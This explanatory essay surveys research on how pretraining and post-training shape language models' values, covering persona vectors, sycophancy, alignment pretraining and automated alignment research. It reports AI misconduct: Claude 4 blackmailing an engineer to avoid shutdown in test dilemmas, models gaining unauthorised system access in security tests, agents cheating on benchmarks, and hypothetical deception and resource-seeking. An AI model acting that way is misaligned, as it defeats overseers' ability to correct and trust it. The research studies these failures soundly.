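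The company's experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each could therefore supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Even a rank-1 adapter can hold several million bits, which explains why it did as well as full fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned at most 5.3 million bits from about 5.3 million answers. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce that training too.

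This puts reinforcement learning within hobbyists' reach. *Tina* reports that reinforcement learning with a LoRA improved the reasoning performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by more than 20%, at a small fraction of the usual cost.

The limit applies to how much the rewards reveal about the goal, not to how much a model can work out from them. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet a program can use them to become better than any human player. The limit may also hold only for the common methods that learn from a single score per answer. A method that also trained the model to predict what happens in its environment could learn much more from each attempt.

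In their planted-number test, Tan and colleagues compared supervised and reinforcement learning directly by training the same kind of rank-4 adapter with both SFT and GRPO. In a version with shorter secrets, most questions asked for a detail from a fictional personnel record in the prompt. A few asked for a random two-digit code that appeared only as the correct answer and contained 6.6 bits of information.

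Both methods taught the model to answer the ordinary questions perfectly. SFT also stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none because the model rarely guessed them correctly. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training set, the model got only zero to ten of its 1,536 guesses right. The more often it guessed a code correctly, the more likely that code became, but the effect was too small to count as storage.

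GRPO does store what the model already says often. In a separate test with three-digit addition, both methods reached about 94% accuracy or slightly more, but SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO about 57. The experiments used one small model and artificial tasks, but they isolate the difference between the methods well because both used the same adapter.

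### The proofs of 2026

A random code is the hardest case for reinforcement learning because a model cannot reason its way to it. By contrast, a model can reach a mathematical proof through steps that each make sense. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which addresses a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the difficulty of algebraic calculations open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed these results on his blog.

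Nobody had written these proofs down before, so the models can't have copied them from pretraining text. This rules out "it was already there" in the sense that a model can only repeat what it has read. Training may still have only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, because small gains at each step compound over a long proof, as in the ten-step example.

A proof checker also makes rare successes useful. If a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, a person would probably give up looking for it, but software such as Lean can reject the other 9,999. When answers can be checked this way, pass@k measures something close to practical ability, and a model could produce a new theorem even if reinforcement learning had not extended the range of problems it could solve.

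There appears to be no public account of how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing time during use each contributed to these proofs. Outsiders can't measure this because neither company has released the base models. A fair test would give the base model a good prompt, the same proof checker and as many attempts as the finished system had. If the base model succeeded, that would show that post-training had mainly reduced the computation needed to find the proof. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that post-training taught the model a new kind of step or that the base model made too many small mistakes to finish.

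## Tracing where a model's values come from

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their base models private, but the developers of some open models publish the weights they saved during pretraining and after each later stage. Researchers can use these checkpoints to look for when a value first appears. Tracing a value is harder than tracing a mathematical skill, because an early checkpoint that shows no sign of the value may lack it or may have it but be unable to express it.

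### What a comparison of checkpoints can miss

The simplest method is to ask every checkpoint the same questions and see when the answers change. But a base model may continue a question about immigration with more questions, which a grader would probably score as neutral. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer, so an apparent change of opinion may partly be a change of format. Worked examples in the prompt help the base model answer, but they also suggest what kind of person is answering, so the experimenter may introduce the values being measured.

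Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which may reveal a trait that its answers don't show. They usually look for traits that correspond to a single direction in that activity, so they may miss traits represented in more complicated ways. Finding a direction also doesn't show that it affects the model's behavior.

Another method scores each training example by how strongly it pushed the model towards some behaviour. Researchers tried this on Olmo 3 7B after preference training had made it more likely to affirm a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-scoring example favoured complying over refusing, while the lowest-scoring one favoured refusing. But some example always scores highest, and the scores don't explain why the model became more like the first example than the second.

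Each training stage also starts from the model the previous one produced, so a single sequence of checkpoints can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training sequences, including preference training before reinforcement learning and the reverse, with balanced data in every stage except the last. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) aims to isolate preference training by first giving its base models supervised fine-tuning on 19,748 examples that a language model had judged irrelevant to all 66 values on its list.

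### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general account of where an assistant's values come from. To predict text written by all kinds of people, a model has to learn to portray all kinds of characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. The three researchers work at Anthropic and say the idea is not original to them.

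The theory treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) · P(answer | character)

Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that the Assistant is courteous and a 40% chance that it is curt. A training example contains a polite answer that a courteous character would give 90% of the time and a curt one 30% of the time. Multiplying each character's starting probability by its chance of giving that answer yields 0.54 and 0.12, so the chance of a courteous Assistant rises to 0.54 / 0.66, or 82%. This calculation has the same form as the reweighting formula. Marks and colleagues think that a strict version of this account, in which fine-tuning only updates these probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

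Some of their evidence comes from how models generalize from training. For instance, the theory explains emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write flawed code without telling the user becomes malicious in other ways too. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious. The theory also explains why a model trained only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German will answer in German when told that it is Pangolin. The model has learned a fact about a character and uses it when playing that character.

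Other evidence comes from behaviour that no developer would have rewarded. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. That answer almost certainly came from pretraining text. It isn't evidence that the model wants to make paperclips, because the researchers' opening words had invited a secret goal.

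Evidence from inside the models is more direct. Features found in a base model usually represent similar concepts after post-training. A direction that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may unfairly favour their theory, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

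In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the reader argued, so the theory would also have seemed to fit if training on such code had left the model harmless. A defender replied that the flaws in the training data were unusually blatant, and that the theory predicts only an increase in malice, not a malicious model. The critic conceded that the model trained on nineteenth-century bird names was harder to explain away, since few modern writers use those names. Predictions made before an experiment would still be better evidence than explanations of known results.

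### What the theory leaves open

*The Persona Selection Model* explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character in every context, that the model always stays in character, or that it portrays the character well. It also allows that post-training can teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so in post-training the model learns both the format and that the Assistant knows it.

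This last concession matters for values because if post-training can give the Assistant a skill that no earlier character had, it might also give the Assistant a new motive. A commenter asked what difference between abilities and dispositions would rule this out, and the theory as stated doesn't include one.

Some evidence suggests that post-training does more than choose a character. In one Anthropic experiment, the user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and the message stopped just before the result. The task would be a simple dice problem if the coin landed heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each outcome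 a probability of about 50%.

The Assistant wasn't speaking, so its preferences had affected text outside its own lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the network itself may have acquired similar preferences. They also cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models, which made up less than 1% of all features in one case. Many of these features concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. A small share of new features could still have a large effect on values, and Marks and colleagues say they have no good way to judge how much new learning these features represent.

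They are therefore unsure how complete their theory is. If it is complete, understanding the Assistant's intentions would be enough to predict how the whole system behaves. At the other extreme, the network could have goals of its own and merely play the Assistant.

### How to compute a persona vector

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether characters' traits form before post-training. They used 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophantic (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impolite and humorous.

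At any layer, a model's activity on a token is a list of numbers, usually several thousand. A persona vector is the average activity when the model expresses a trait minus the average when it expresses the opposite:

v = (mean activity, trait) − (mean activity, opposite)

If evil answers average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). Anything the two sets share, such as subject and language, mostly cancels out.

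Base models don't reliably follow instructions to behave in a certain way. The researchers instead described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue passages about what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They used 20 situations with five wordings each, which gave 100 continuations for each side of the comparison. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept those that were coherent and clearly expressed the intended trait.

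To test a vector, they added it to the model's activity while it wrote:

new activity = old activity + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction. μ is the typical length of the activity at that layer, so c sets the size of the push as a fraction of μ. If the vector represents evil, steering with it should make the answers more evil. In one set of tests on base models, unsteered text scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and steering raised that by about 13 points. This was a clear effect but far from a complete change of character.

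Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier checkpoints couldn't produce suitable text, so the vectors may have formed sooner. The evil trait reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from the early checkpoints also worked on the finished, post-trained model, although later ones generally had a larger effect. This is good evidence that post-training reused something from pretraining, but the direction changed along the way. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, but it means that only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction.

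The results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining. One exception was the vectors for evil, which had almost no effect on the finished model when they came from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens.

### Is a direction the same as a value?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets a persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. For values, however, that strength may be most of what matters. Any model that can write a convincing villain needs some representation of evil, just as a novelist has to understand cruelty without being cruel. Adding the vector can make the finished Olmo model more evil, but this doesn't mean that the model values evil without it.

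A value also involves trade-offs, so two models could have the same direction for sycophancy and make quite different choices. The direction could show that a model represents flattery, but not whether it would flatter a user about a poem and still correct a dangerous mistake about medicine.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's pattern of sycophancy forms mostly during post-training. It examined 29 families of checkpoints, recording the cases in which an opposing opinion changed a checkpoint's verdict. It then scored how closely each checkpoint's pattern resembled the finished model's, with 1 meaning that the patterns match. The median score for base models was 0.03 and the highest was 0.31. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, supervised fine-tuning raised the score to between 0.39 and 0.89, and preference training raised it to between 0.78 and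 0.97.

The overall amount of sycophancy changed much less, by a median of 0.11 on the study's scale, and it fell in some models and rose in others. Measuring only the amount would have missed most of what post-training did. Checkpoints from a parallel training route for Olmo 3 never scored above 0.23 against the same finished model, so the pattern was not a general result of becoming an assistant. It seems that pretraining supplies the ability to be sycophantic and the details of post-training determine when the model uses it. These results are still compatible with reweighting, because a base model with the right prompt might reproduce the finished model's pattern.

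### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' opinions through post-training. It put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or taking no side.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca's synthetic instructions barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration.

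Preference training on two popular datasets usually had less effect than supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is a little too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, compared with 0.38 from supervised fine-tuning. But their explanation for the generally small changes is convincing. The better and worse answers in these datasets often differ in style but take the same side, so comparing them teaches the model little about which side to take.

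They tested this with 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of a position and one against. DPO on these pairs raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supporting answer was preferred, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposing it when the opposing answer was preferred. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method with a penalty for departing from the starting model, changed support by no more than 0.02 in either case.

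Simple reweighting would produce this lopsided result. A model might support a position 30% of the time, oppose it 5% of the time and otherwise stay neutral. If training makes support ten times more likely relative to the other responses, support rises to 81%. The same tenfold increase for opposition raises it only to 34%. Opposition then looks harder to teach only because it started from a lower probability.

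An opinion on one topic is a rough proxy for a value. Someone may oppose immigration because of wages or because of culture, and this method treats both as the same. The method also starts from the base model's default answers, so it can't show whether a better prompt would have drawn the later opinion from the base model.

### Olmo 3 and the problem of refusals

Another group of researchers measured a wider range of values in Olmo 3 7B, with 43,960 requests that each set two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged which value the answer favoured, and the researchers turned these contests into a score s for each value using the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many rankings of chess players:

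P(value A beats value B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Values related to safety, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training. Values such as luxury and sexual freedom fell first and then rose. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. The scores are relative, so a value can fall because others rose, even if the model would still give up as much for it as before.

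Refusals make these results harder to interpret. For some values, the highest-scoring answer was usually a refusal. A model could show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining to copy something. Any training that makes a model refuse more will therefore seem to strengthen many values at once. Olmo's supervised data included examples written to teach safe behaviour, so more frequent refusals may account for much of the rise.

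The researchers wrote new requests and marking schemes that avoided refusals. The values still changed together to some extent, which suggests that refusal is part of a broader tendency towards caution. This makes it unlikely that post-training adjusted 265 values separately. In another test, the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in part of the preference data so that training favoured safety. This changed the model's values more than the original order did. As in the experiment on immigration, training had a larger effect when it pushed the model further in a direction it already leaned.

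In the same series of Olmo checkpoints, preference training weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic persona vectors but also made the model less cautious. Both results can hold because a model can comply with more harmful requests without becoming more malicious. Other research has found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a single safety score can hide two opposite changes.

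### Truthfulness stays and refusal changes

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast by comparing directions in a model's activity before and after post-training. They calculated a direction for truthfulness by subtracting the model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones. This direction was nearly the same in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When applied to the post-trained model's activity, a classifier built from the base model distinguished true from false statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for one built from the post-trained model itself.

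Such a direction shows that a model distinguishes truth from falsehood, but not that it values honesty. A deliberate liar needs the same distinction.

For refusal, they compared activity on harmful and harmless requests. They then removed the resulting direction from the finished model to see whether it would stop refusing harmful requests, and added it to see whether it would start refusing harmless ones:

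| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Finished model | 1% | 100% |
| Separately fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the finished model. This is some of the best evidence that post-training changes how a model represents a behaviour as well as how often the behaviour occurs. It also fits the finding that many of the new features in post-trained models concern refusal.

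This evidence doesn't show that post-training created refusal from nothing. The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 59% of harmless ones. Adding the base model's direction to the separately fine-tuned model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The separately fine-tuned model had the same base as the finished one but different post-training data, and its refusal direction still worked fairly well in the finished model. Both post-training runs may have built on something already in the base model. The base model's direction may also be a poor estimate, since removing it lowered the base model's refusals only from 21% to 17%. Du and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of an answer, so they would have missed cases where the base model avoided a request in another way.

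### Could heavy reinforcement learning create new motives?

Most of these studies used models trained with modest amounts of reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning had little effect on the scores for values, the persona vectors or the pattern of sycophancy. But an earlier model, Olmo 2 32B, acquired most of its pattern of sycophancy during that stage.

With much heavier training on difficult tasks, a language model might acquire aims that no character in its pretraining text had. Programs that started from random weights have learned to play Go better than any human through reinforcement learning alone, without copying human games. Their goal-directed behaviour can't have come from a character in pretraining text, because they had no pretraining text.

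A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* quoted a detailed version of this worry from the forecast *AI 2027*. In that scenario, developers first train an honest and helpful assistant, then train it intensively to complete long tasks. This training gradually changes the assistant's idea of honesty to permit whatever helps it succeed. The assistant also learns to gather information and resources, because these help with almost any task. At first it does so to be helpful, but reasoning back to that purpose every time is inefficient, so training removes the step and the model pursues resources for their own sake. The commenter expects heavy training to distort the existing character rather than replace it.

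In another version of the argument, training rewards the model's best reasoning, which may eventually be better than anything people have written. Success would then depend less on the parts of the network that imitate human writers and more on new parts. Values that depended on the human characters might not carry over.

One reply is that the new parts needn't contain any goals. Getting better at algebra doesn't give a model any particular goal, and developers still reward it for doing what the user asks and can alternate this training with more training on character. Even on this view, rewarding relentless focus could strengthen the character of the single-minded AI from fiction, so the model might become dangerous by selecting an old motive rather than forming a new one.

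Marks and colleagues add that a network is likely to reuse its existing ability to portray people with goals, because this is simpler than building a new source of goals. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that their theory did not become less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They expect that as the amount of post-training grows, the argument that it adds little will weaken.

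They also describe how a model could develop a new aim without developing a new character. If training rewards a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character holds a given user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as though it wanted to keep the user talking, even though none of the characters has that aim.

Deception could work in the same way. A model might be able to portray both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn either to have Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a search for signs of a lying character might find nothing. One commenter proposed testing this by training a detector on ordinary lies by the Assistant and checking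 whether it also catches the switch to Bob.

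## Training a value in and checking that it holds

Developers who worry about unintended motives also need reliable ways to train in the ones they want. They can choose what kind of text to train on and when in training to use it. Several experiments have compared these choices, and their results depend heavily on how much the tests differed from the training data.

An invented value makes the choices easier to compare. Suppose a developer wants a model to leave a share for people who turn up after the decision whenever it divides, schedules or uses up anything, even if nobody knows whether anyone will come. Pretraining text contains similar practices, such as farmers leaving the edges of a field for gleaners and hospitals keeping beds free. But it probably contains few examples of people who apply the idea to theatre seats, meeting agendas and soup alike.

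### Examples, pairs, principles and stories

The most direct training material is a set of demonstrations. The developer writes conversations in which the assistant plans a dinner for 40 guests and sets four portions aside, then trains the model on them with SFT. These conversations show what to do but not why, so they are as consistent with a rule about catering as with the value.

With preference pairs, the developer ranks an answer that sets portions aside above one that doesn't. DPO builds on the reweighting formula, which gives the reward for an answer y when solved for r:

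r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO changes the model to increase

σ( β log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − β log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) )

Here y₊ is the better answer, y₋ is the worse one, and σ converts any number into a probability. Because only the difference counts, the model learns little from what the two answers share. If both set four portions aside and one is more polite, the model learns to be polite. This is probably why popular preference datasets changed models' opinions on immigration so little.

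The developer can also write an essay that states the principle and argues for it, for instance on the grounds that people who arrive late often have the least control over their time, or a story about a character who always lays an extra place at the table. Essays and stories look like pretraining text, so they suit pretraining or midtraining, whereas conversations and pairs are mostly used in post-training. The same document can also be used in more than one stage. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how Anthropic uses its constitution, a 20,000-word description of the values and character it wants its model Claude to have, in both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

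Training a model on documents about how it should behave can change what it learns from later demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed. The dinner conversations fit both "be careful with food" and "think of latecomers", and such documents could make a model more likely to learn the second.

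### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

Novels, news reports and research papers often describe AI systems behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, at roughly $35,000 per model. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most documents about AI removed. Others were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a temptation and either resists it or gives in.

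The main test consisted of 4,174 short dilemmas, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself instead of to its developers. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The researchers also tried adding the aligned documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

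| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

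Including aligned documents throughout training cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about 8. After all the models went through the same SFT and DPO, which included ordinary safety data, the odds were still lower by a factor of about 3.5. Adding documents at the very end of training had the largest effect on the base model, but most of that advantage disappeared in post-training.

The evidence that training on writing about bad AI makes models worse is less consistent. Filtering it out helped, but adding misaligned documents throughout had only a small effect, and after post-training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may target a behaviour more easily if the model has seen it early. When they added the documents late, the post-trained models did get worse, making misaligned choices about 45% of the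 time.

It is doubtful how much of this amounts to a value. Each matched question had about 2,800 aligned documents on average, and even the textbook questions had the same two-option format and dealt with similar temptations. Scores on a test of the main human personality traits hardly changed. Olmo 3 7B, trained without these documents, made misaligned choices 15% of the time on the matched questions. Its pretraining differed in many other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can reach the same score without the documents.

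### The same documents before reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers tried these documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three runs. One used 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, another used as many misaligned ones, and the third used none. All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or amplify the documents' effect.

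On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. On most tests in conversation, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained without these documents, so the subject matter may have helped more than the behaviour described.

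The three averages did not differ significantly in agentic tests, where a model acts through tools over several steps. These included tests of whether the model would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks. Across all the unfamiliar tests, further reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents did.

The two experiments agree where their tests overlap. Tice and colleagues' models were too small for realistic agentic tests, so they could not have found the failure that OpenAI found. Unlike the smaller models, OpenAI's also reasoned before answering and went through reinforcement learning. The smaller models trained on up to 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, 16 times as many as OpenAI used. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because 500 million tokens at the end of training also had a large effect on the small models, although OpenAI's larger model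 had probably seen far more other text.

Tice and colleagues' results are good evidence that documents can change which action a model predicts for an AI in a described dilemma, and that modest post-training doesn't erase the change. OpenAI's results show that such a change can happen without affecting what a model does when it works on a task. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a large model saw these documents throughout pretraining and then went through heavy reinforcement learning.

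### Training a character with a LoRA

Some character training is within a hobbyist's reach. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used rank-64 LoRAs to train 11 characters into each of three open-weight chat models with four to eight billion parameters. Each character started from about ten handwritten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous character, for example, was that it was not afraid to tease gently.

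A stronger model answered a set of prompts with these ten statements in its instructions, while the model in training answered the same prompts without them. DPO then trained the model to favor the stronger model's answers over its own. The partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on this text to fill in details that the statements had left out.

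To avoid relying on a model's description of itself, the researchers gave it two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. Another model judged which trait it had picked. The researchers used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits by preference. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after the models were trained for the same character, so they had moved towards much the same personality. The trained characters were also harder to break with hostile prompts than characters produced by instructions or by steering the model's internal activity.

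This is stronger evidence about a model's manner than about its values, as Maiya and colleagues partly acknowledge. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. Most of the traits in the ranking also describe how someone talks. A model can become reliably more supportive without any change in what it would sacrifice to help someone.

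### Why reasons carried further than examples

Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used three of these dilemmas to compare training data for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
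| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the first training set showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test, but the rate of misbehavior fell by only a third. To get better answers, the researchers had the model write new ones with an added instruction about honesty, rules and human oversight, then removed the instruction before training. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, keeps its instruction in during training. The actions in the new answers were no better, but the model now explained them in terms of its principles.

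In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, so the data was less like the test. It still worked as well as 28 times as much data that was closer to the test, and it gave the best result on a separate, broader audit. Its quality depended mostly on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misaligned rate was 19%. The researchers had used the dilemmas to compare many versions of their data, so the broader audit is better evidence that the training generalized.

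Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also trained base models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Some showed characters setting boundaries or coping with criticism. Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction, which included public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. Their models were smaller, and much of the fiction was about plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories explained why the characters acted as they did, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature made the stories work.

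Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's runs had no safety training, so the two results don't contradict each other. A developer can't assume the gains would survive months of training on coding alone.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They suggest that when the model faced a dilemma with tools, it acted the way pretraining had led it to expect an AI in a dramatic story to act. It behaved even worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. On this explanation, which resembles the persona selection model, the documents and stories change how likely the model is to act as each of the characters available to it. The constitution is new information, but most of the virtues it describes already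 appear in the pretraining data.

### Automating the search for better training

AI agents can now do much of this trial and error. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and shared their scores. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

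Each score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed:

closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to work on every benchmark to score at all. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result did not generalize, much as Anthropic's training on near-copies of its dilemmas had not.

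Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods beat those ideas on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

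Success also depends on having a good benchmark, and nobody has one for most values. In three automated projects at Arcadia Impact, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores, and the scores often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

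*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an Anthropic researcher's judgment rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious training data also transferred badly. Events that summer point the same way. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

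### Prompting the base model

A developer who has trained a model to allow for latecomers should first check what the base model does. Suppose the fine-tuned model sets something aside for them in 85% of 200 planning tasks, none of which mentions latecomers, while the base model does so in 6%. The developer then tells the base model that the planner grew up in a house where somebody always came home late, and its rate rises to 40%. Since that hint doesn't state the principle, the base model must have supplied much of it, so fine-tuning has mostly reweighted a tendency that was already there.

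The result is harder to interpret if the hint has no effect, but a two-sentence statement of the principle raises the figure to 80%. In that case, the base model can understand and apply the value, but the value came from the prompt. If any such statement counts as a reasonable prompt, almost no value that people can explain would count as new to a capable model. Reporting the least explicit prompt that works is more informative. A two-sentence prompt of 300 characters contains at most 2,400 bits, so fine-tuning may have added no more information than that and made it permanent.

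If even the full statement fails, the case for a new value is stronger. The developer should still try worked examples and several wordings, because base models follow instructions badly. Tice and colleagues averaged their results over eight versions of each prompt for a similar reason.

### Situations unlike the training data

The training conversations were about dinners and theatre seats, so the developer next tests the model on dentists' appointments, water in a reservoir and memory on a shared server. Some tasks should be in other languages, and some should have the model make real bookings through a tool. Keeping something back should require a sacrifice, such as lost ticket sales, and the developer should record how much the model gives up. If it leaves a tenth of the theatre empty, it should make a roughly comparable sacrifice in other tasks. The developer should also include cases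 where keeping something back is wrong, such as when there is only one dose of antivenom and the patient is already in the room.

If the model keeps something back in 70% of the new tasks and gives the patient the antivenom, it has learned something much broader than a rule about catering. This doesn't show that the value is new to the model. Emergent misalignment also spreads widely, probably because the model already grouped the traits involved. A value that pretraining had barely touched might well spread less at first.

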